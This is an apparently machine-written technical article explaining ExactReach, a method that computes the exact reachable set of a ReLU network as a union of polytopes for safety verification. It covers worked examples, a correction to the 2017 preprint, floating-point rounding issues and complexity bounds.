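# ExactReach: computing the exact reachable set of a ReLU network as a union of polytopes

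## Reachable sets and the safety of ReLU networks

ExactReach computes the reachable set of a ReLU neural network, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. The network's only nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. ExactReach computes the reachable set without approximation, as a union of polytopes (convex shapes with flat sides). Reachable sets are mainly used to verify safety, by proving that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output.

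Xiang, Tran and Johnson introduced the method at Vanderbilt University in December 2017, in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*. They named the three functions in their code but not the method. The name ExactReach came from *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), a survey whose first version appeared in 2019. The caption of its table comparing 18 algorithms reads, "We name the method if it does not have a name." The documentation of the survey's code library, SISL's *Solvers*, also lists the method as ExactReach.

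### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Write z₀ for the input. Layer i multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ, and then applies the ReLU to each entry separately:

sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and then zᵢ = max(0, sᵢ).

The first of these steps is an affine map. Each entry of the vector belongs to one neuron. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the output is an affine map of the last hidden layer. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases.

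A neuron is on when its value before the ReLU is positive and off when it is negative (at exactly zero the two cases give the same output). An activation pattern is a record of which neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is known, nothing nonlinear remains: every ReLU that is on copies its input, and every ReLU that is off outputs zero. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes this with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For a network with one hidden layer the output is then

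y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

which is a single matrix times x plus a single vector. More layers make the chain longer, but a chain of affine maps is always an affine map.

The formula holds only for inputs that produce the pattern. For each neuron, the pattern requires the value before the ReLU to be at least zero or at most zero. Under a fixed pattern that value is an affine function of x, so each condition is a linear inequality and the matching inputs form a polytope. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for networks of any depth, with one inequality per hidden neuron. It also notes that two neighbouring regions can share the same affine map, so a region need not be the largest one on which the network is affine.

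A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out by hand. Let y = max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x − 1), with x between −2 and 2.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Outputs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | −1 to 1 | x + 1 | 0 to 2 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 3 − x | 1 to 2 |
| off | on | none | – | none |

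The last pattern cannot occur, because it would need x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 at once. The reachable set is the union of the sets in the last column, which is the interval from 0 to 2. ExactReach computes the same kind of union for larger networks, but it works forward one layer at a time instead of listing the whole network's patterns in advance.

### Polytopes and linear programs

A polytope can be written in two standard ways. One is a list of linear inequalities, Cx ≤ d, with one row of C and one entry of d for each flat side. The other, which works only if the polytope is bounded, is a list of its vertices. The polytope is then their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Xiang and colleagues, who say "polyhedron" and use inequalities, tested their method on a cube of inputs, three numbers each between −1 and 1. Describing that cube takes six inequalities or eight vertices. The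 gap grows quickly with dimension, so a cube in 20 dimensions takes 40 inequalities or more than a million vertices.

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function over a polytope given by inequalities, or just of finding whether the polytope contains any point. Verification needs both versions. If the values entering a layer lie in a known polytope, two LPs give the smallest and largest value a neuron can have before its ReLU, and so determine whether the neuron is always on, always off, or on for some inputs and off for others. An LP can also check whether two polytopes overlap, by finding whether any point satisfies the inequalities of both.

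When no point satisfies all the inequalities, multiplying them by suitable nonnegative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction, which anyone can check by arithmetic. For example, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0.5 cannot both hold, because rewriting the second as −z ≤ −0.5 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.5. The multipliers (here 1 and 1) form a Farkas certificate. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers output these certificates as fractions, so that a small separate program can check them in exact arithmetic and nobody has to trust the LP solver.

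### The safety question

For a network F and an input set X, the reachable set is

R = {F(x) : x in X}.

The user also specifies an unsafe region U in the output space. The network is safe on X if R and U have no point in common, and unsafe otherwise. The result depends on the user's choice of X and U. For an image classifier, X is often the set of all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and U contains the outputs in which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

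If the reachable set R is a union of polytopes and the unsafe set U is a polytope, safety can be checked by solving one LP for each polytope in R. Xiang and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated network with two outputs. They chose two unsafe squares, each two units wide, centred on (0, 0) and (0, 5). The reachable set did not intersect the first square but overlapped the second, so the same network with the same inputs was safe under one specification and unsafe under the other.

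It would be much cheaper to run the network on many inputs and look at the outputs. This can settle the question in one direction, since a single unsafe output proves the network unsafe. It can't settle it in the other, because X normally contains infinitely many points and a ReLU network can change sharply between two that someone tested. Three neurons are enough to show this. The function

y = 1000·[max(0, x − 0.510) − 2·max(0, x − 0.511) + max(0, x − 0.512)]

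is zero everywhere except between 0.510 and 0.512, where it rises to 1 and falls back. A test at every multiple of 0.01 gives zero each time. A finer grid would catch this particular spike, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for images even a coarse grid is hopeless.

Adversarial attacks are a better test than trying points blindly, because they typically follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that these attacks can also miss counterexamples. They trained 26 networks both to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a small margin and to classify correctly any nearby inputs that an attack found. They then discarded every chosen input that a stronger attack could find. That left 206 counterexamples that common attacks miss, in networks that would look robust to anyone who relied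 on those attacks.

Xiang and colleagues used sampling only to check their result. They computed 8,000 outputs from a grid of inputs, and all of them fell inside their reachable set. A single point outside it would have exposed a mistake in the method or the code, but the samples alone could not show where the remaining outputs lie.

### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

Liu and colleagues judge verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when that is true. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is still essential for safety, because wrongly reporting that a property holds can put an unsafe network into service, which is worse than the time lost to an unnecessary "unknown".

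Both words describe an algorithm, and a program that implements a sound algorithm can still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of one benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Cross-checking between tools could not expose the error because no other tool had found a counterexample on that benchmark. Zhou and colleagues then planted counterexamples of their own and found bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

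Most sound verifiers reduce computation by using an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may also contain outputs that never occur. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set, so the network is safe. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may consist only of the extra outputs. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) call a correct program that a tool reports as incorrect a false alarm.

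A single neuron can produce both outcomes. Let s, its value before the ReLU, range from −2 to 2, and let z = max(0, s). Suppose the network outputs the pair (s, z). The true pairs form a bent line, flat from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and then rising to (2, 2). A common over-approximation, the triangle relaxation, replaces this line with the triangle with those three points as corners. The triangle is convex, so a single LP can handle it.

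- Suppose the unsafe region is z ≥ 2.5. No point of the triangle is higher than 2, so the neuron is safe, and the over-approximation has proved it.
- Suppose instead that the unsafe region is s ≤ 0 together with z ≥ 0.5, which would mean a neuron that is off and still has a sizeable output. That never happens. But the triangle contains the point (0, 1), so the check fails and the result is a false alarm.

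Checking the exact set takes two LPs, one for each segment. On the flat segment, z = 0, which contradicts z ≥ 0.5. On the rising segment, z = s, so s ≤ 0 implies z ≤ 0, which also contradicts z ≥ 0.5. Neither LP has a solution, so the neuron is safe.

The false alarm in this example depends on the unsafe region having two inequalities. The triangle is the convex hull of the bent line, and a region given by one linear inequality touches a convex hull only if it touches the original set. In larger networks, a region given by one inequality can also cause a false alarm. For example, interval arithmetic bounds each neuron in the table's two-neuron network separately. The first neuron outputs between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed range of y = z₁ − 2z₂ is −2 to 3, but the true range is 0 to 2. An unsafe region of y ≥ 2.5 therefore gives a false alarm. Reaching y = 3 would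 require x = 2 for the first neuron and x ≤ 1 for the second, which is impossible because both neurons receive the same x, but interval arithmetic ignores this constraint.

An exact reachable set has no extra points, so any contact with the unsafe region is a real violation. ExactReach is therefore complete as well as sound. Urban and Miné explain that no tool can automatically decide correctness for every program, so each tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness. ExactReach gives up generality by accepting only networks built from affine maps and ReLUs. These networks have finitely many activation patterns, so it can work through all the cases. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so over-approximation remains attractive despite the false alarms.

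### Reachability, optimization and search

Liu and colleagues sort verification algorithms by three basic ideas. Reachability methods propagate a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and compare the output set with the specification. Optimization methods treat the network as a constraint and solve for an input that violates the property, or bound how badly any input could violate it. Search methods look for a violation by dividing the problem into cases, such as smaller input sets or different activation patterns, and usually use one of the other two ideas to guide the search.

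ExactReach is a reachability method. The most similar methods in the survey, Ai2 and MaxSens, also work layer by layer, but they over-approximate the reachable set, so they are sound but not complete. The survey implements ExactReach with polytopes given by inequalities and notes that star sets, a later representation, could replace them.

The strongest current tools combine these families of methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place. It propagates linear bounds through the network, a fast way to over-approximate the reachable set. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tightens them. For smaller networks it also uses mixed integer programming, an optimization method in which some variables, here the on/off states of the ReLUs, must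 be whole numbers.

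## How ExactReach carries polytopes through a layer

ExactReach keeps a list of polytopes, which at first usually contains just the input set. Each layer replaces every polytope on the list with one or more new ones. The reachable set is the union of the polytopes on the list after the last layer.

### The steps in one layer

Let Q be one of the polytopes entering a layer with k neurons, weight matrix W and bias vector b. The version that Liu and colleagues implemented handles Q as follows.

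1. Apply the affine map to get S = {Wz + b : z in Q}. These are the values the neurons can have before the ReLU.
2. Split S by activation pattern. There are 2ᵏ patterns, numbered h = 0, 1, …, 2ᵏ − 1, and the binary digits of h record which neurons are on. The points with pattern h fill one orthant (the higher-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant), where the "on" coordinates are at least zero and the "off" coordinates are at most zero. The part of S in that orthant is S_h.
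3. Discard S_h if it is empty, which an LP can determine.
4. Multiply every point of S_h by P_h, the pattern's diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. This sets the "off" coordinates to zero and leaves the others alone.
5. Add the resulting set, O_h = P_h S_h, to the new list.

The second step uses one matrix inequality, (I − 2P_h)s ≤ 0, where I is the identity matrix. The i-th diagonal entry of I − 2P_h is −1 if neuron i is on, which requires s_i ≥ 0, and 1 if it is off, which requires s_i ≤ 0. If the last layer has no ReLU, it needs only the first step, which leaves the number of polytopes unchanged.

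The affine map is awkward when inequalities describe the polytope. If W is invertible, substituting z = W⁻¹(s − b) into the old inequalities gives the new ones. But a layer often has more neurons than inputs, so W has no inverse. For example, a layer with three inputs and seven neurons maps a cube to a shape that is at most three-dimensional, and describing that shape in seven-dimensional space takes equations as well as inequalities. The survey's code converts the polytope to a list of vertices, maps each vertex, and converts the result back to inequalities.

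Xiang and colleagues do the steps in a different order. They write the pattern's conditions in terms of the layer's input z: if Q is Cz ≤ d, the piece for pattern h consists of the points with

Cz ≤ d, (I − P_h)(Wz + b) ≤ 0 and P_h(Wz + b) ≥ 0.

An LP can then discard empty pieces before the program maps anything. Both orders give the same sets.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs that fill the square from −1 to 1 in each direction, and two neurons with

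s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.

In matrix form, W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and b = (0, −1). The affine map sends the square's corners to (2, −1), (0, 1), (0, −3) and (−2, −1). The image is the diamond |s₁| + |s₂ + 1| ≤ 2, centred on (0, −1). It reaches into all four quadrants, so every pattern occurs.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Corners of the piece S_h | Output set O_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | the same triangle |
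| on | off | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1), (0, −3) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| off | on | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) |
| off | off | (0, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, −1), (0, −3) | the point (0, 0) |

The last two output sets lie inside the triangle. The reachable set is therefore the triangle plus a segment along the horizontal axis, and half of that segment extends beyond the triangle's corner at (1, 0). This set is not convex, so no single polytope can describe it.

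ExactReach keeps all four sets, including the two redundant ones. *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that removes some of this redundancy by handling one neuron at a time. The method splits the set where that neuron's value is zero, projects the negative part onto zero, and drops the projection if the other part contains it. In this example it ends with two polytopes, the triangle and the long segment. The order of the neurons changes the intermediate sets but not the final one.

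### Why the result is exact

We can prove that the union of the sets O_h is exactly the layer's output set by showing that the union and the output set contain each other.

For any z in Q, let s = Wz + b, and let h be the pattern in which a neuron is on exactly when its entry of s is positive. Then s lies in S_h, and P_h s = max(0, s), since P_h keeps the positive entries and replaces the others with zero. So the layer's output for z lies in O_h, and the union contains every output the layer can produce from Q.

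Let y be any point in O_h. By construction, y = P_h s for some s in S_h, and s = Wz + b for some z in Q. The "on" entries of s are at least zero and the "off" entries are at most zero, so again P_h s = max(0, s). So y is the layer's output for z, and the union contains only outputs the layer can produce from Q.

Each O_h is also a polytope. An affine map sends a polytope to a polytope (if the original is bounded, its image is the convex hull of the mapped vertices). Intersecting the image with an orthant only adds linear inequalities, and multiplying by P_h is another affine map.

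This extends to a whole network by induction. The input set is a polytope or a union of polytopes. Suppose the list after layer i − 1 describes exactly the values that layer can output. By the argument above, the outputs of layer i for each polytope on the list are exactly a union of polytopes. Combining these unions gives all the outputs of layer i, so the list after layer i is also exact, and no error builds up with depth.

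*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves a similar theorem for the whole network at once. It treats the values in every layer as variables, forms one polytope for each pattern of the whole network, and takes the union. Projecting that union onto the input and output variables gives all pairs (x, F(x)). ExactReach, as described above, discards each layer's inputs, so its final list gives the outputs without the inputs that produced them.

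### Checking the final list

Solving one LP for each polytope on the final list shows whether it overlaps an unsafe polytope. In the worked example, let the unsafe region be z₁ ≥ 0.9 and z₂ ≥ 0.4, where z₁ and z₂ are the two neurons' outputs. Adding these inequalities gives z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.3, but every point of the triangle has z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, so the triangle misses the region. The two segments and the origin also miss it because each has a coordinate equal to zero, so the layer is safe.

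If the user instead specifies a safe region that is a single polytope, the check is still easy. For each of the region's inequalities c·y ≤ d, an LP maximizes c·y over each polytope on the list. The inequality holds on a polytope if the maximum there is at most d.

A safe region that is a union of polytopes is harder to check. Suppose it consists of two boxes, one with z₁ from 0 to 1 and the other with z₁ from 1 to 2, both with z₂ from 0 to 1. The segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) lies inside the union but not inside either box, so testing the boxes one at a time would wrongly report a violation.

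The correct test is whether a reachable polytope contains a point outside all the boxes. Such a point must violate at least one inequality of every box. If the safe region has M polytopes with r inequalities each, there are rᴹ ways to choose one inequality from each. Each choice gives an LP that maximizes the margin by which a point violates all the chosen inequalities at once. Two boxes in the plane need 16 such LPs for each reachable polytope, but ten boxes could need more than a million. Xiang and colleagues' definitions allow such safe regions, but their experiment uses unsafe squares, which avoid the problem.

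### What merging the pieces loses

Ai2, which Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) introduced in *AI2*, avoids a growing list of polytopes by over-approximating the reachable set. In the survey's polytope version, it splits and maps the set as ExactReach does, then replaces the pieces with their convex hull, so each layer takes in one polytope and outputs one.

In the worked example, the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), which has twice the area of the true triangle. It contains (0.9, 0.4), so it overlaps the unsafe region that the exact check ruled out, causing a false alarm. Another convex shape, such as the zonotopes (polytopes symmetric about a centre) used in the original Ai2, would not help, because any convex set that contains all the pieces also contains their hull.

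The extra points can also cause problems in later layers. Suppose the next layer computes p = max(0, z₁) and q = max(0, z₁ − z₂ − 0.5), and the network outputs y = p − q − 0.9. Then y is the smaller of z₁ − 0.9 and z₂ − 0.4, so it is at least zero exactly when (z₁, z₂) is in the old unsafe region. Carrying the exact pieces forward gives a largest output of −0.15, at the input (1, −0.25). Carrying the hull forward gives 0.1, at the unreachable point (z₁, z₂) = (1, 0.5). If the unsafe region is y ≥ 0, ExactReach proves the network safe, while the hull gives a false alarm even though the specification is now a single inequality.

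### The projection missing from the 2017 preprint

The formula in the original preprint contains a mistake. Xiang and colleagues treat three cases separately: all neurons on, all off, and a mixture. For the mixed case they first write the output correctly as y = P_h x, where x is the vector before the ReLU. But their next formula for the output set, equation 12, has y = x. Theorems 2 and 3 repeat the omission, as does the pseudocode for a layer. (Theorem 3 also has a sign error in one of its bounds, which the pseudocode does not share.)

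Their drawing of the two-dimensional case shows the mixed pieces flattened onto the axes, which is what they meant. The survey writes S_h as Î_h, and its equation 5.8, O_h = P_h ∘ Î_h, includes the projection.

There appears to be no corrected version of the preprint. In February 2018, *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, by Xiang, Tran and colleagues, extended the method to control systems and repeated the mistake. The projection appears in one line of the proof but is missing from the theorem.

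In the worked example without P_h, the piece with the first neuron on and the second off stays below the horizontal axis. The formula then includes the output (2, −1), which is impossible because a ReLU never returns a negative number. It also misses the outputs of every input with x₁ + x₂ > 1, an eighth of the square. For example, it misses (2, 0), the output for the input (1, 1).

So the printed formula can be wrong in both directions. If the unsafe region were z₁ ≥ 1.5 and z₂ ≥ 0, a program using it would report the layer safe when it isn't. Restoring P_h makes the proof work, so the error doesn't undermine the method, but the survey's formula is the better starting point for implementing ExactReach.

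### The 2017 experiment

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a random network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. They ran the computation in Matlab on a personal computer with 4 GB of memory, using the Multi-Parametric Toolbox for the polytope operations.

The first layer's seven neurons have 128 activation patterns, but most of the pieces were empty, so the layer produced only 20 polytopes. By the end there were 1,250. The computation took 1,238 seconds without parallelization, which is a long time for a network with 49 hidden neurons. Each polytope's pieces can be computed independently, so the work is easy to divide, but running it on four cores still took 705 seconds, only about 1.8 times as fast.

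Checking a specification against the finished set was much simpler, with at most 1,250 small LPs for each of the two unsafe squares.

The only independent test of the set compared it with 8,000 sampled outputs, all of which lay inside it. This is some evidence that the set is not too small. It also suggests that the program included the missing projection, since a set computed from the printed formula would probably have left some samples outside. The paper gives the grid spacing as 0.05, but that would require 68,921 points, whereas a grid of 8,000 has 20 points per axis.

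The samples cannot rule out that the computed set is too large. The whole plane would pass the same test, and so would the convex hull in the worked example. The "unsafe" verdict is therefore open to doubt, because the overlap with the square centred on (0, 5) could in principle consist of outputs that never occur. A sampled output inside the square would have confirmed the verdict, but Xiang and colleagues do not report one. Testing for extra points requires choosing points in the computed set and finding inputs that produce them.

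### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proof of exactness assumes arithmetic on real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, rounding downwards, this gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. The paper argues that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the ideal, full-precision network, which is the wrong target if the aim is to verify the network people run.

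Rounding affects both ExactReach's computation of the reachable set and the network itself. The survey's code stores the polytopes in double precision, so a rounding error can shift a boundary slightly or make a very thin piece look empty. Exact fractions would avoid this but would be slower. The network also rounds its own sums when someone runs it, and even a perfectly computed set doesn't account for that rounding.

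The worked example can show the second problem. Let the unsafe region be z₁ ≥ 0.8 and z₂ ≥ 0.2. In real arithmetic it touches the reachable set at one point, (0.8, 0.2), which the input (1, −0.2) produces, so the layer is unsafe. In double precision, the verdict for this input depends on the order of the two subtractions in the second neuron. Computing (x₁ − x₂) − 1 gives 0.19999999999999996, which is just outside the unsafe region, but computing (x₁ − 1) − x₂ gives 0.2, which is inside.

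An over-approximation can allow for rounding errors by making its set slightly larger. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents one such verifier, DeepZ, which is designed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic. If ExactReach enlarged its polytopes in this way, they would no longer be exact, and contact with the unsafe region would no longer prove a violation.

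Ladner and colleagues describe how the organizers of VNN-COMP had to decide what counts as a violation when tools disagree. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a fixed tolerance. This loosened the constraints, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample that was valid only for the loosened one.

The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. If the output satisfies the unsafe condition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and a tool that reported the property as proved loses 150 points (a correct answer earns 10). If the output satisfies the condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample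 still gets full points, but the organizers don't use it to penalize other tools.

Under these rules, the category of the input (1, −0.2) would depend on how the reference program ordered the subtractions. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Specifying which software to use makes the classification reproducible, but the reference program also rounds, so its result cannot show whether a borderline counterexample is valid in real arithmetic.

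## Why the number of polytopes grows and what it costs

The running time of ExactReach depends on how many activation patterns the program tests, how many non-empty pieces it keeps, and how much work it does on each piece. These can differ greatly. For example, a program may test a quadrillion patterns to find a thousand pieces, or it may never finish the first affine map and so test no patterns at all.

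### The worst-case bound

A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ activation patterns, so it turns each polytope on the list into at most 2ⁿ new ones. If the input set consists of N₀ polytopes and the layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons, the final list has at most

N₀ × 2^(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L)

polytopes. Xiang and colleagues give this bound and note that the real number is usually smaller because many pieces are empty. Their test network had 49 ReLUs and one input polytope, so the bound is 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The program found 1,250.

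When ExactReach discards an empty piece, it also avoids testing every later pattern that would have started from it, so it didn't have to test all 2⁴⁹ patterns. Each polytope entering a layer of seven neurons needs 128 tests, and no list was longer than 1,250 polytopes, so the whole computation needed fewer than a million tests.

A network reaches the bound if all its biases are zero and the input set contains the zero vector. Every layer then maps zero to zero, and zero satisfies every pattern's inequalities because they all allow equality. No piece is empty, so the survey's version of ExactReach would keep all 2⁴⁹ polytopes. For typical weights, nearly all of them would contain only the zero vector.

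### Counting pieces with hyperplanes

There are far fewer pieces with the full dimension of the input set than there are activation patterns. A first-layer neuron switches between on and off at the inputs where its value before the ReLU is zero. These inputs form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The full-dimensional pieces are the regions between the hyperplanes.

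With n neurons and d inputs, there are at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. This is a 1975 result by Thomas Zaslavsky. Montúfar and colleagues add in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that an arrangement reaches the maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, with no special alignments such as parallel planes.

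We can derive the sum by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. Each new hyperplane adds one region for every existing region it cuts. The number of regions it cuts equals the number of parts into which the earlier hyperplanes divide it. Counting those parts is the same problem with one fewer hyperplane and one fewer dimension, so we can apply the argument repeatedly.

Seven neurons on three inputs therefore give at most 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 full-dimensional pieces, not 128. The terms count the whole space, the planes, the lines where two planes cross and the points where three cross. For a cube, only the planes and crossings that lie partly inside it count, which is how Xiang and colleagues could get just 20 pieces from their first layer. A bounded input set does not lower the maximum, though, because shifting or shrinking the arrangement can bring all the crossings inside, as *On the Number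 of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) explains.

The saving depends heavily on the number of inputs. For a layer of 50 neurons, the bound is as follows.

| Inputs free to vary | Maximum number of full-dimensional pieces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 13 billion |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Once there are as many inputs as neurons, the hyperplanes can produce every pattern and the bound gives no saving at all.

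### Deeper layers

Within one piece, everything the network has computed so far is affine, so the next layer's neurons again switch along hyperplanes. A lemma in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies Zaslavsky's sum to each piece, with d replaced by the dimension of the piece's image. An affine map never raises the dimension, so each layer of the 2017 network, which has three inputs, can multiply the number of full-dimensional pieces by at most 64. Over seven layers this gives a bound of 64⁷, or about 4.4 × 10¹², which is still billions of times too high.

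Most of the remaining gap probably comes from neurons that never switch within a piece. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) tightens the bound by not counting these neurons. As the pieces get smaller, fewer hyperplanes cross each one. After the first layer of the 2017 network, the number of polytopes roughly doubled per layer on average, as it would if a single neuron switched within each piece.

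Carefully chosen weights can make the number grow much faster. Consider the function

t(x) = 2·max(0, x + 1) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) − 2,

for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half and stretches each half to full length. Applying t ten times takes ten layers of two ReLUs, and every layer doubles the number of pieces, which gives 1,024. If the same 20 ReLUs were in one layer, they could make at most 21. The general lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues also grows exponentially with depth. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives it as being of the order of (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^(n₀) for L layers of n neurons and n₀ inputs, which for this example is again 1,024.

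Each of the 1,024 pieces has the same output set, the interval from 0 to 1. The reachable set is just that one interval, but ExactReach would list it 1,024 times.

Random networks behave differently from this one. Hanin and Rolnick prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that the average number of regions in a randomly initialized network has upper bounds that do not depend on depth. The 2017 network had random weights, so its count of 1,250 polytopes is a poor guide to the number in a trained network.

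It is also hard to predict how many polytopes the list will contain. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting the regions is intractable in general, even for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, approximating the number is also hard.

### The work on each piece

The affine map can be a bottleneck on its own, because the survey's code needs a list of each polytope's vertices. A box with d free inputs has 2ᵈ vertices, so a 784-pixel image with every pixel free gives about 10²³⁶, far too many to list. This problem doesn't depend on activation patterns, so it would occur even in a network with a single ReLU.

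The number of inequalities per polytope is less of a problem. Each ReLU can add one, so after seven layers a piece of the 2017 input cube might have 55 (six from the cube and 49 from the neurons), but most would be redundant. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights the average region has at most 2d faces, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network. With three inputs, that is six. Their theorem is about regions of the whole input space, and the sides of a bounded input set add some faces, but it suggests that the pieces stay fairly simple even as their number grows rapidly.

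### The survey's benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the methods in their survey using their own implementations, which they wrote for readability rather than speed. On their smallest network, which had two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, ExactReach took 55.8 seconds to verify a simple bound on the output. Reluplex, a complete verifier that searches through activation patterns, took 0.0014 seconds.

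The two layers need at most 4 + 16 = 20 tests, so exponential growth can't explain the running time. Much of that time was probably overhead, such as compiling the Julia polytope library on first use. Ai2, which carries only one set from layer to layer, took even longer, at 250.5 seconds.

The second test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues combined three networks, 25 images and two perturbation sizes to get 150 robustness properties. ExactReach finished none of them within the limit of 2,500 seconds per property. The images have 784 pixels, which made converting to vertices infeasible. Even without that conversion, ExactReach would have had to try 2²⁵⁶ patterns for the 256 neurons in the first layer. Reluplex did not finish any of the properties either.

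The third test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network, based on an early prototype, has five inputs: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and five outputs, which score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The property to verify was that the network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. Liu and colleagues made this easier by fixing the heading and both speeds, so that only distance and direction could vary. ExactReach hadn't finished after 24 hours, while Reluplex proved the property in 2,911 seconds.

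The code tests a layer's activation patterns one by one, and a layer of 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ of them. At a million tests a second, the first layer alone would take about 36 years. With two free inputs, at most 1,276 of those patterns correspond to full-dimensional pieces.

A better search would find those pieces quickly. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes a depth-first search that fixes the state of one neuron at a time and uses an LP to drop a partial pattern as soon as no input can produce it. If the 50 lines are in general position, testing both states of each neuron in every surviving piece takes at most 41,750 LPs for the first layer.

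The program timed out because it enumerated by brute force, so the timeout doesn't measure the size of the exact reachable set. The set could still be large, because the program never reached the later layers, which could multiply the number of pieces.

### What NP-completeness implies

Better programming cannot remove every hard case. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) describes verifying a ReLU network, which means deciding whether any permitted input gives an unsafe output, as NP-complete. This result is usually credited to Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on Reluplex. The problem is in NP because a "yes" answer has a short proof, the right activation pattern, from which one LP finds the input. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can also be rewritten as a question of this kind.

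Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a simple way to do the rewriting. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or C", where the task is to make every clause true at once. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four ReLUs. The clause "A or B or C" contributes

⅔·[max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)] − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

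to the output. This is 0 if all three variables are false and ⅓ if one, two or three are true. (For "not A", replace a with 1 − a.) Soltanalian proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. With m clauses, the output can therefore reach m/3 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for these formulas.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every verification problem in polynomial time. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

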